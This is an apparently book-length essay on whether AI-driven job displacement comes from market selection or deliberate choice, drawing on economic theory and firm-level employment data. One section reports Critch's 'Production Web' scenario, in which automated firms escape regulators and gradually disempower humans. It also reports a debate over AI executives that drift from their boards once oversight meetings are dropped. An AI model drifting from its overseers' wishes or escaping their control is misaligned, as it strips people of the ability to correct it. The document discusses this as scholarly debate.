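The pair with the most to gain has the widest range of prices that suit both sides, so it is the most likely to agree. It makes the first trade 60 per cent of the time, and trading then ends with a gain of $80. Otherwise, two less valuable trades take place, with a combined gain of $60. The average total gain is $72, or 90 per cent of the maximum. If traders ignored their values and costs, everyone would eventually trade and the total gain would always be $60, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

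An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that its traders are clever, just as a segregated street is poor evidence that its residents are intolerant. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) later explained the result by the rules that define a market, which produce high efficiency as long as people follow them. Other economists took up the method. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes its purpose as finding out what the market mechanism does by studying traders who have no strategy.

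No trader in the experiment grows or goes bankrupt, so the experiment isn't an example of selection. It does support the more general claim that the rules can produce results we might have credited to the people.

How much they contribute to the result is open to dispute. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which the result depended crucially on an unnoticed detail of the trading rules. Gode and Sunder cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after each trade, which gave every trader a fresh draw.

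The budget constraint is even harder to treat as just a market rule. An ordinary auction doesn't stop a buyer with $500 in the bank from paying $80 for a room she values at $60. She refuses because she knows what the room is worth to her and doesn't want to lose money. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) similarly argues that the programs are more rational than people had believed. They don't look for the best deal, but they accept only deals that leave them better off, and they would need further skills in a more complex market.

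Clever traders can even make a market less efficient. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* describes a simulation in which restricting what smart traders could do raised efficiency.

Another limit is that allocative efficiency counts only the gains of those who trade. If a hotel chain and its vendor struck the best possible deal for both of them, the measure would be 100 per cent even if 400 people lost their jobs as a result.

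### Explaining a practice by its effects

Biologists say that animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Natural selection justifies explaining an organ by its effect. Social scientists have often explained customs by their effects too, but without offering any counterpart to natural selection. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, for example, held that religious rituals exist because they promote solidarity.

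The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He read Marx as holding that a society has a particular economic structure because that structure helps its productive power grow. Cohen thought this could be a good explanation if it rested on a "consequence law", a general truth that whenever a practice would have a certain effect, the practice comes about. We may have evidence for such a law before we know how it works. If factories grow in every industry where large factories produce more cheaply, we can reasonably say that they grow because size lowers costs, even if we don't know whether owners worked this out or small factories went bankrupt.

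Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, replied that we need to know the mechanism. Two things can regularly occur together because a third causes both. Elster argued that a benefit can explain a practice only if the benefit somehow leads people to keep the practice going.

His demand is a useful test of claims about AI. Suppose someone says that hotels use AI support because it weakens support workers' bargaining power and so lowers their wages. Lower wages across the industry help every chain that employs support workers, especially those with the largest human teams, so selection among chains would, if anything, favour the ones that had not bought the system. The explanation could still be true if hotel owners had agreed on the plan, but then it would describe an intention and would need evidence of an agreement.

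Cohen's argument is stronger on what we can know, since a doctor may know that a drug works before anyone knows why. In most actual cases, though, Elster's is stronger, because social scientists rarely have anything like the repeated, controlled comparisons needed to establish a consequence law without a mechanism.

### Resilience without a history

In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Philip Pettit (2000) accepted that in most functional explanations the "black box" between a practice and its benefit is empty, because nobody has found a selection process inside it. He treated firms as an exception, citing Alchian as well as Nelson and Winter.

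He first showed that Elster's side has the same problem. Rational-choice theorists explain behaviour outside markets by self-interest, but people mostly help a friend or return a call because it is the thing to do, usually without calculating their own interest.

The second step was to give self-interest a standby role. People follow habit and custom until doing so hurts their own interests too much. Then "alarm bells" ring, and they usually start to think about their own advantage. Self-interest can therefore limit what people do even when they aren't thinking about it.

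Pettit next asked what a cause that never acts could explain. He imagined a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, but they would push it back if something knocked it sideways. They therefore explain why its path is resilient, but not why the ball started or is still moving. A resilient path is one the ball would keep to despite a range of disturbances.

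Finally, Pettit applied the same reasoning to functional explanation. Golf clubs may have spread only because people enjoy golf, but they also let prosperous members meet useful business contacts. If fees rose sharply, members would consider leaving, notice that they would lose these contacts, and stay. The contacts then explain why the clubs are resilient, even if they had nothing to do with how the clubs arose. Pettit thought Cohen's consequence laws made good sense if read as claims about resilience.

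This resembles the "virtual" cause in the example of the hotel managers who followed a consultant's fashion. In Pettit's terms, the alarm bell would ring when the finance director noticed that support costs had doubled after a return to human staff.

Pettit's argument still requires showing a mechanism, but one that would operate after a disturbance rather than one that has already operated. Such a mechanism can be harder to observe. The best evidence would come from actual disturbances, such as hotels that lost their AI system for a few months and then either restored it or found they could manage without it.

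Pettit also described a case where his approach may fail. Some sociologists say that unequal rewards exist because they get people to fill important but unattractive jobs. If a society abolished unequal rewards and suffered for it, everyone might notice, but no individual could restore the unequal rewards. Only a body such as the government could, and he left open whether it would.

The layoff trap has the same feature, since no firm can restore the lost sales on its own. On Pettit's account, we should therefore expect AI support to be resilient and human staffing to be fragile, even if the firms together would be better off with human staffing.

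### The walking group and the Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied a similar idea to the future of AI. An agent-agnostic process tends to produce the same result no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch also calls such processes robust, but says "resilient" may be the better word.

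Critch gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it.

In the example, though, everyone in the group shares the aim of reaching the restaurant, so the arrival is intended even if it doesn't matter who leads. We therefore can't infer that nobody intends a result just because it would happen no matter who acted.

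Critch's main example, the "Production Web", has no such shared aim. He tells the story in four versions, and events move much faster in the last one than in the others.

1. Companies buy software that manages staff, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. One of them develops software that can also do engineering, and within a few years nearly all their human workers have gone, with generous retirement packages. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit.
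2. Software replaces engineers first, and managers follow.
3. Banks automate in order to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance.
4. Software organisations that negotiate deals on their own have arrangements with almost every major company within 150 days, and they soon build their own factories.

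All four end with human extinction. In the slower versions, the companies have supplied people with cheap goods for years, so their harm is hard to show in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production gradually uses up or destroys resources such as farmland and drinking water.

In Critch's view, competition acts as a control loop. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns the heating on whenever a room gets too cold, whatever the cause. Similarly, competition replaces slow ways of producing with faster ones, whichever job or company changes first. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent, though he gives a rough definition for readers who want to.

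He describes the cause of the disaster in two ways. In the first, many agents each played a significant part and none was primarily responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control. He regards the two as compatible, like a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the same body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests making sure every agent strongly prefers not to marginalise people, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure and creating more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

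Which firm acts is unimportant only if many others could take its place, which is more plausible for hotel chains than for the builders of the most capable models. Suppose 30 vendors could each release a cheap system that replaces most support staff, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. Persuading one vendor never to release its system lowers the chance to 95 per cent, while a rule that halves every vendor's chance lowers it to 79 per cent. With only two vendors, the chance is 19 per cent, and either measure lowers it to about 10 per cent.

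### Whether aligned firms would do this

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Critch's story depends on AI systems that fail their owners. He agreed that competition would make firms automate, trade quickly and invest heavily even if their AI systems were "aligned", meaning that they did what the people they worked for wanted. But competition doesn't determine how those firms spend the proceeds. If the AI that runs a company is aligned with shareholders who need food and air, it has good reason to warn them of the danger and to spend the company's money on keeping them alive. Christiano also thought that a firm could look after human interests while losing very little competitiveness.

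Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same. Every board would like all the others to stop, but they fail to agree. Critch concluded that researchers should work on how companies and countries can bargain with one another. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners satisfied day to day while moving away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment, and that the obvious remedy is to fix that misalignment.

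Part of this disagreement is about cost. If a firm reinvests all its profit and grows by 10 per cent a year, a rival of the same initial size that gives 1 per cent of its profit to human purposes grows by 9.9 per cent. After a century, the first firm is only about 10 per cent larger. If the rival has to give up half its profit, it grows by 5 per cent, and the first firm ends up about 105 times its size. Christiano's objection is strong if human oversight costs a firm around 1 per cent of its profit. Critch's argument works only if oversight costs much more, at least during the years when companies are automating fastest, and he gives no figure in his story.

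Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, added that the governments of leading powers already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would let these governments know what was coming, and that there are few enough leading powers to make a bargain feasible. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system would take over the world.

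Structural displacement is a much smaller claim than extinction, and Christiano's objection does not refute most of it. An AI system that served a hotel chain's shareholders perfectly could still replace every support worker and pay out the savings as dividends. Alignment would matter for whether people kept control of the decisions.

### Armies as well as firms

Companies also operate in countries that compete with one another, as in Critch's third version. Allan Dafoe, who studies how governments and companies should manage AI, had made a broader argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinists hold that technology develops along its own path and that society has to adjust. Many historians and sociologists reject this because, when they study an invention closely, they find that people could have chosen differently.

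Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales. In one workshop over ten years, personal choices and local politics may decide which design wins. Over centuries and across many states, military and economic competition limits which choices last, because a society that rejects a powerful technology risks losing wars or markets to one that accepts it. His argument therefore applies best to long periods and large populations, and only where competition is strong enough to harm a society that stays behind.

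Japanese history illustrates both conditions. In the 1630s Japan's government banned the building of large ocean-going ships. No foreign navy forced it to reconsider, and the ban lasted more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and the government lifted the ban the same year. Someone studying Japan in 1750 would have found a society in control of its technology, but a comparison of 1600 with 1900 shows that the control was temporary.

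Japan's rulers saw the threat and deliberately changed course, so they were not passive victims of selection. A long-run trend can therefore be hard to avoid even when people with power and foresight choose each step. Similarly, two rival governments might each intend to automate their armies without either intending the resulting changes to work and decision-making in both countries.

### Where selection is weak

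A review of Critch's post objects that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against changes they dislike. A chain with $100 million in reserves that loses $4 million a year by keeping its staff could keep going for 25 years. Public bodies are even better protected, because a tax office that answers its phones inefficiently does not go bankrupt. So if it automates, we need to look for the person who decided it should.

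Time is often the tightest limit. The chains that favored gadgets needed 24 years to go from a tenth of all rooms to half, even though they were growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest. Only that gap in growth rates changes in the next table.

| Extra growth of AI chains, percentage points a year | Years to grow from a tenth to half of all rooms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 225 |
| 5 | 46 |
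| 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 12 |

AI products change every few months, so a chain's current system will be long out of date before anyone could tell from growth alone that it was the better one. If AI support spreads through an industry in three years, most of the spread must have come from imitation or deliberate decisions.

Profits also have to depend on the practice. Suppose customer support costs a hotel chain 2 per cent of its revenue and AI halves that. The chain gains 1 per cent of revenue, which a slightly better location or a cheaper loan could outweigh. Selection would be much stronger for an outsourcing company that sells only customer support, because the same technology could determine whether it makes a profit.

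Selection has little effect in an industry with few firms. With only two chains, neither may happen to try the profitable practice, and both may earn enough to survive whatever they do. Regulation can also weaken selection by removing the difference between firms. If the law obliges every hotel to offer guests a human agent, no chain can grow by abolishing its agents. This works only if the law covers the relevant competitors. A national rule can protect hotel staff fairly well, since guests have to come to the hotel, but a call centre can lose its clients to a competitor abroad.

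Records of individual firms can help separate selection from decisions. In the example at the start, the average fell from 9.6 support workers per 1,000 rooms to 8 only because rooms moved from one kind of chain to another. The average would also be 8 if the AI chains still owned a tenth of all rooms and the other chains had cut their teams from 10 to about 8.2. Somebody in each of those other chains would then have approved the cuts or let them happen, and we would again have to ask what those people knew and wanted.

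## What firm-level records show

Economists have used firm-level records to separate changes inside firms from shifts between them, most thoroughly for the labour share, which is the part of a firm's value added that it pays to its workers. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and energy it buys. A hotel that sells $10 million of rooms and meals, buys $4 million of supplies and pays its staff $3.6 million has a value added of $6 million and a labour share of 60 per cent. The labour share of the whole US economy has fallen in recent decades, and the fall began long before chatbots were introduced.

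### Splitting a falling average into its parts

Suppose a luxury hotel chain pays 70 per cent of its value added to workers and a budget chain pays 40 per cent. Both add the same amount of value, so their combined labour share is 55 per cent. Over ten years, each chain's labour share rises by two points, but guests move to the budget chain, which now produces 80 per cent of the value added. The combined labour share is then 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 42 = 48 per cent, a fall of seven points even though the share rose at both chains.

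Write *S* for a firm's labour share and ω for its weight, meaning its part of the industry's value added. The industry's labour share is the sum of ω*S* over all firms. If Δ stands for a change and the other values are the starting ones, the industry's labour share changes by

Σ ωΔ*S* + Σ *S*Δω + Σ ΔωΔ*S*.

Within-firm change, Σ ωΔ*S*, is how much the overall labour share would have changed if the chains had kept their weights. Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2, or +2. Reallocation, Σ *S*Δω, is how much it would have changed if only their weights had changed. Here it is 40 × 0.3 − 70 × 0.3, or −9. The interaction, Σ ΔωΔ*S*, measures the combined effect of firms' weights and labour shares changing together, and here it is zero.

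The interaction can also account for an entire fall in the average labour share. Suppose both chains start with a labour share of 55 per cent and each makes up half the industry. The budget chain becomes fashionable, charges more for its rooms and grows to 80 per cent of the industry, while its labour share falls to 40 per cent. The luxury chain's staff have fewer guests to serve, so its labour share rises to 70 per cent, and the average falls to 46 per cent.

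| Change in percentage points | Guests move to the budget chain | The budget chain becomes fashionable |
|---|---|---|
| Within-firm change | +2 | 0 |
| Reallocation | −9 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −9 |
| Industry total | −7 | −9 |
| Simple average of the two chains | +2 | 0 |
| Total minus simple average | −9 | −9 |

The last two rows give a cruder split that economists also use, which treats the difference between the industry figure and the simple average of its firms as reallocation. That difference is −9 in both columns, even though the budget chain used little labour from the start in one case and changed to using little in the other. Finding out whether anybody chose the change requires the finer split, because a firm that has changed how it works has managers who can explain why.

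### The labour share and the typical firm

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) applied the cruder split to the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover six sectors with about 80 per cent of US employment and output. They also separately counted the effect of firms that closed and firms that opened. For manufacturing, where the census measures value added, they found the following changes in percentage points.

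| | Wages and salaries | Wages, salaries and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of surviving firms | −2.93 | −0.24 |
| Reallocation among survivors | −13.15 | −18.67 |
| Firms that closed | −5.14 | −5.46 |
| Firms that opened | +5.15 | +5.89 |
| Total | −16.07 | −18.48 |

When benefits such as health insurance are included, the average surviving firm's labour share hardly changed over thirty years, while the sector's fell by more than 18 percentage points.

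Outside manufacturing, the only available measure was the ratio of payroll to sales, which is rougher. In retail, the average surviving firm's ratio rose by 4.39 points, but the sector's fell by 0.85. Reallocation among survivors lowered the ratio in every sector, but other changes outweighed this effect in services, where the ratio ended slightly higher, and in finance, where it rose by more than three points.

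Autor and colleagues attribute the pattern to the growth of "superstar" firms. In their model, a firm's labour share is α/*m*, where α is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 per cent more labour, and *m* is the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If α is 0.66, a firm that charges 10 per cent above that cost has a labour share of 60 per cent, and one that charges 65 per cent above it has a labour share of 40 per cent. The most productive firms can charge well above their own costs and still undercut their rivals. If customers can compare prices more easily, these firms win more sales, and the industry's average labour share falls towards theirs.

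Tougher competition also squeezes each firm's margins, which raises its labour share. The overall share therefore falls only if enough sales move to firms with lower labour shares, which in the model requires a few firms to be very far ahead of the others. The data fit this account reasonably well. In manufacturing, when the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by an extra 10 percentage points over five years, the industry's labour share typically fell by an extra 1.5 percentage points.

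Critics of American competition policy suspect instead that this concentration reflects too little competition among large firms, because the authorities have stopped too few mergers. Autor and colleagues answer that the industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth, and that Europe had similar trends even though its authorities were stricter. They accept that weak enforcement may matter in particular industries, such as healthcare.

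### Stars that rise and fall

Kehrig and Vincent (2021), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found that the labour share of US manufacturing fell from 61 per cent in 1967 to 41 per cent in 2012, while the typical factory's labour share rose by more than three percentage points. They used about 1.7 million observations of individual factories and found similar results when they grouped the factories into firms.

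Half of manufacturing value added came from factories with a labour share below 62 per cent in 1967, and below 32 per cent in 2012. Jobs shifted towards low-labour-share factories much less than value added did, so a small number of factories produced much of the value with a modest part of the workforce.

Kehrig and Vincent then asked how so much value added had ended up in factories with low labour shares. They took the factories that operated throughout the period, whose combined labour share fell 22 points, from 55 per cent in 1982 to 33 per cent in 2012. Changes within factories would have lowered the total by only 4 points if each factory had kept its 1982 weight. Reallocation between factories would have raised it by 5 points, to 60 per cent, if each had kept its 1982 labour share. The remaining change, about −23 points, comes from the interaction of the two, as factories whose labour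 shares fell also grew.

This is compatible with the figures in Autor and colleagues' table, because their reallocation row includes the interaction. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that firms with low labour shares simply came to dominate their industries. Because the calculation uses each factory's 1982 labour share for the whole thirty years, the interaction would also include a factory that became a superstar in 1990 and dominated its industry from then on. But Kehrig and Vincent also found that a factory in the lowest fifth of its industry by labour share had nearly a 60 per cent chance of being outside that group five years later. They call such factories "shooting stars", and few of them match the description of a firm with a lasting advantage.

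How these factories' labour shares fell is even more relevant to displacement. In the five years before a factory appeared in the lowest fifth, its labour share fell by 18 points relative to other factories, and higher value added accounted for 17.7 of those points. Its workforce had not shrunk relative to other factories', and its wages had barely changed. Kehrig and Vincent could compare prices where the census recorded quantities as well as sales, and they found that factories with low labour shares charged more than their competitors. They conclude that strong demand was an important cause, since better technology alone would normally make products cheaper.

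So workers' share of an industry's income can fall for decades even though the factories responsible treat their workers much as other factories do. A manager who raised the price of a popular product lowered that share without having to think about it. If a trade union had looked for the factories that squeezed wages hardest, most of those it found would not have been responsible for the decline.

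Both studies have a weakness that AI could make worse. Census value added does not subtract the services a factory buys. If a factory replaces its own accountants with an outside firm, its payroll falls while its measured value added stays the same, so its labour share drops even though people still do the work. Autor and colleagues used other data to correct for bought services, and the link between concentration and falling labour shares became stronger. Ignoring a hotel's payments to an AI vendor would likewise count the vendor's income as value added by the hotel.

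### Young workers in exposed jobs

The records relevant to AI are mostly counts of workers, which can fall because a firm dismisses people or because it doesn't replace everyone who leaves. Suppose a hotel chain has 1,000 support workers, and 200 leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If it dismisses nobody but hires only 100 people in a year, the team shrinks to 900.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs other firms' payrolls. They followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

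Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This gap between two sets of young workers doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Total employment of people this age in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent.

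Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Customer service representatives follow the general pattern. In ADP figures reported by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, employment fell among the youngest and stayed fairly stable or grew among older workers.

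The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and among the young this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young people because of AI, departures should have risen. Dismissals may still play a part elsewhere. A study of unemployment claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed work.

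The researchers also drew on data about how people use Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for workers from those where it mostly helps workers do them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI did the tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it helped, especially for experienced workers. Base pay changed little in either case, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares.

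An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a decline of 16 per cent. The later figure of 19 per cent measures something different, so the increase isn't a trend. On the newer measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

The older figure came from comparing jobs within the same firm, which helps separate firms' choices about which jobs to cut from shifts in employment between firms. If a struggling hotel chain cuts every occupation by 10 per cent, jobs exposed to AI shrink at the same rate as other jobs, and the comparison finds no gap. But if many such chains happen to employ young people in exposed jobs, the raw figures still show a gap. The 2026 version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, repeats the within-firm comparison. Its estimates for young workers are still negative, but their precision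 varies with the sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

The evidence that individual firms turned away from young workers is therefore weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to small new companies, which would be absent from the data because ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm. Including ADP clients that started or closed during the period made little difference, but that check still excludes firms that never used ADP.

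### Rival explanations for the gap

Critics offered other causes as soon as the first version appeared. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Others pointed to remote work, education and the aftermath of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, controlling for one at a time.

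| What the estimate allows for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, from job advertisements | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. Builders, for example, depend heavily on borrowing but have little exposure to language models. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising. The researchers caution that their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and may work better for factories and construction than for offices.

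Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for reduced junior hiring. Firms may hesitate to hire beginners who will rarely sit near experienced colleagues, which would reduce junior hiring even if AI had no effect. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements in *The Broken Ladder* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, in this study, the link between AI exposure and employment became significantly weaker after accounting for remote work.

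Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied that method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Payrolls record a worker's age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used a measure of how senior each role was. A 40-year-old who changes career can be a junior, so the two measures can differ.

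The effects of remote work and AI on young people's employment are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to suit both. Only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth least exposed to AI. Jobs that people cannot do from home are more informative. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have fairly high exposure but must work in person. Among in-person jobs, young people's employment still grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but remote work and AI could reinforce each other. Research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that firms with remote staff were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

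Of the three controls, education reduces the gap most. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap in the table, and with all three controls the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a second sample, which starts in 2021, education alone cuts the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to determine which interpretation is right, though the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates.

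The pandemic complicates the timing too. Exposed jobs for young people did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on unexposed ones compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points, of which roughly 13 reversed the earlier gain and 17 took them below where they had started. The reversal was more or less complete by November 2022, so it cannot account for the decline since then. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a separate study by Frank and colleagues, found that the decline began before that month.

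National data suggest that the gap may be smaller outside ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points in 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In ADP's data for the same period, it was 13.2 points. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at about 21 and 23 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did better than others in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference between the sources, but not all of it.

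In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records, Tucker found that entry into junior roles had fallen, with the same general pattern by age and industry. The combined evidence makes it quite likely that junior hiring has fallen in office work exposed to AI. It remains uncertain how large the fall is across the economy and how much of it AI caused.

### Following the firms that adopt AI

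Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, so a hotel chain that has never bought an AI system counts as exposed if it employs support staff. ADP removes its clients' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which firms had adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job advertisements to identify adopters, along with the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work.

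*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* compares junior and senior employment at firms that adopted AI with employment at firms that did not. In the version that covers 62 million workers, junior employment at adopters declined sharply after adoption. As in the payroll data, the decline came from fewer people entering junior roles. This evidence is closer to a record of decisions than the labour-share studies are, because it follows the same firm as it adopts AI and then hires fewer beginners.

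This evidence still doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Firms choose when to adopt AI, and a firm that has already decided on a smaller, more senior workforce may advertise for an AI specialist as part of that plan. Job advertisements also miss many adopters. A hotel chain that buys a finished support system from a vendor may never need an AI specialist, so it would count as a firm without AI.

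A comparison between firms can also exaggerate job losses. Suppose two hotel chains each hire 100 beginners a year. One adopts AI and hires 80. The other then finds good candidates easier to get and hires 110. Together the chains hire 10 fewer people than before, but a researcher who treated the gap between them as the fall in hiring would report 30.

The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of the industry those firms represent. If one hotel chain in ten uses AI, and those chains own half of all rooms, adoption is 10 per cent measured by firms and 50 per cent measured by rooms. The Census Bureau asks firms about their use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. But as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, such surveys either don't record workers' ages and occupations or are too imprecise to follow small groups. They also cite estimates that close to half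 of American workers use AI. These estimates indicate how widely people have tried AI, but are a poor guide to how much work it does.

### Why the records cannot settle intention or externality

Comparing adopters with other firms cannot reveal the lost sales in the layoff trap if all firms lose equally. In an example using the ten firms for which integration is free, five have automated. Each replacement saves the firm that makes it 0.3 and costs each of the ten firms 0.05 in sales. The table shows each firm's change in profit per position, both in this case and in one where layoffs destroy no sales.

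| | Layoffs destroy sales | Layoffs destroy no sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm that automated | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Each firm that kept its staff | −0.25 | 0 |
| Difference between them | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All ten firms together | −1.00 | +1.50 |

A researcher who compared the two kinds of firm would find an advantage of 0.30 in both worlds and might conclude that automation was good for business. The loss would show up only in a comparison between whole markets, such as cities where many employers had automated and cities where few had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took a first step by grouping American states according to how much people there use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use it most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But employment figures don't test for the externality in the layoff trap. That would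 require sales data from firms that had kept their staff, and a way to rule out other reasons why customers were spending less.

It is hard to infer a firm's intentions from its payroll records. Suppose a hotel chain hires 100 support workers instead of 200. Its managers may have planned to replace the other 100 with AI. They may have run short of money and bought the AI system later to cope with the calls. Or they may have wanted to hire 200 but found only 100. The record of hires and departures would be the same in each case, and only other evidence from inside the firm, such as a budget written before hiring fell, could distinguish between the three explanations.

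## Capital described as an agent

Payroll records can't show what a hotel chain's managers intended. Some writers think the aim belongs to capital rather than to the managers, and that it outlasts any particular manager. People make similar claims casually, such as "the market demands automation". These claims can mean at least three things, and each meaning needs different evidence.

### Three strengths of the claim

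| Strength | What the speaker claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Many people's choices add up to this result | Nobody can say which people, or how their choices add up |
| As-if description | The whole behaves as though it were maximising one quantity | Predictions based on that quantity fail |
| Literal agent | The whole has an aim of its own, which helps cause what people do | People's motives and circumstances already explain what they do |

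Someone who says "capital wants fewer people in customer support" may mean only that shareholders like lower costs, managers answer to shareholders, and vendors sell managers the software. Anyone who uses this shorthand should be able to name these people when asked.

The ten firms in the layoff trap, in the version where integration costs nothing, fit the as-if description. They act as if they were jointly maximising total savings minus a tenth of the lost sales, and this correctly predicts that every firm will automate. But the fraction is a tenth only because there are ten firms. If they all merged, the whole loss would count and automation would stop. A person doesn't usually reverse an aim because some companies have merged, so we may learn little about what anyone wants from even an accurate as-if description.

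The claim that capital is literally an agent is much harder to support, because it requires capital to have an aim that affects events beyond the effects of managers', workers' and investors' aims. Most writers who describe capital as an agent give no formal criteria for agency, so we have to infer from their arguments how strong their claim is.

### Marx on value that seems to move itself

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compares two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. The exchange ends there, because what he wanted was something to wear. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. Marx writes this second circuit as

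M – C – M′, where M′ = M + ΔM.

M is money, C is a commodity, and ΔM, here £10, is what Marx calls surplus-value. The merchant starts and ends with money, so the exchange makes sense only if the amount has grown. He then has as much reason to trade with the £110 as he had with the £100. At 10 per cent a circuit, he would have about £259 after ten circuits and no more reason to stop than before.

Marx then describes the same process as something value does. Value takes the form of money, then of cotton, then of more money, and he calls it "the active factor". In recent English translations he also calls it an "automatic subject", where an older one refers to its "automatically active character". In *Automatic subject*, Micaloni (2024) argues that "automatic" means capable of moving itself, not responding mechanically to something outside.

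Marx does not seem to be making the literal claim, although the passage sounds like it when read alone. He also writes that value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding to itself and that it lays golden eggs, which would be odd wording for a theory he accepted at face value. He goes on to trace the extra money to workers, who on his account produce more value in a day than their wages cost. Most economists now reject that theory of value, but the argument is relevant here because it starts with a thing that seems to grow by itself and traces the growth to dealings between employers and workers. In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote about ten years earlier, Marx similarly describes money as a relation between individuals that appears as a metal or a stone.

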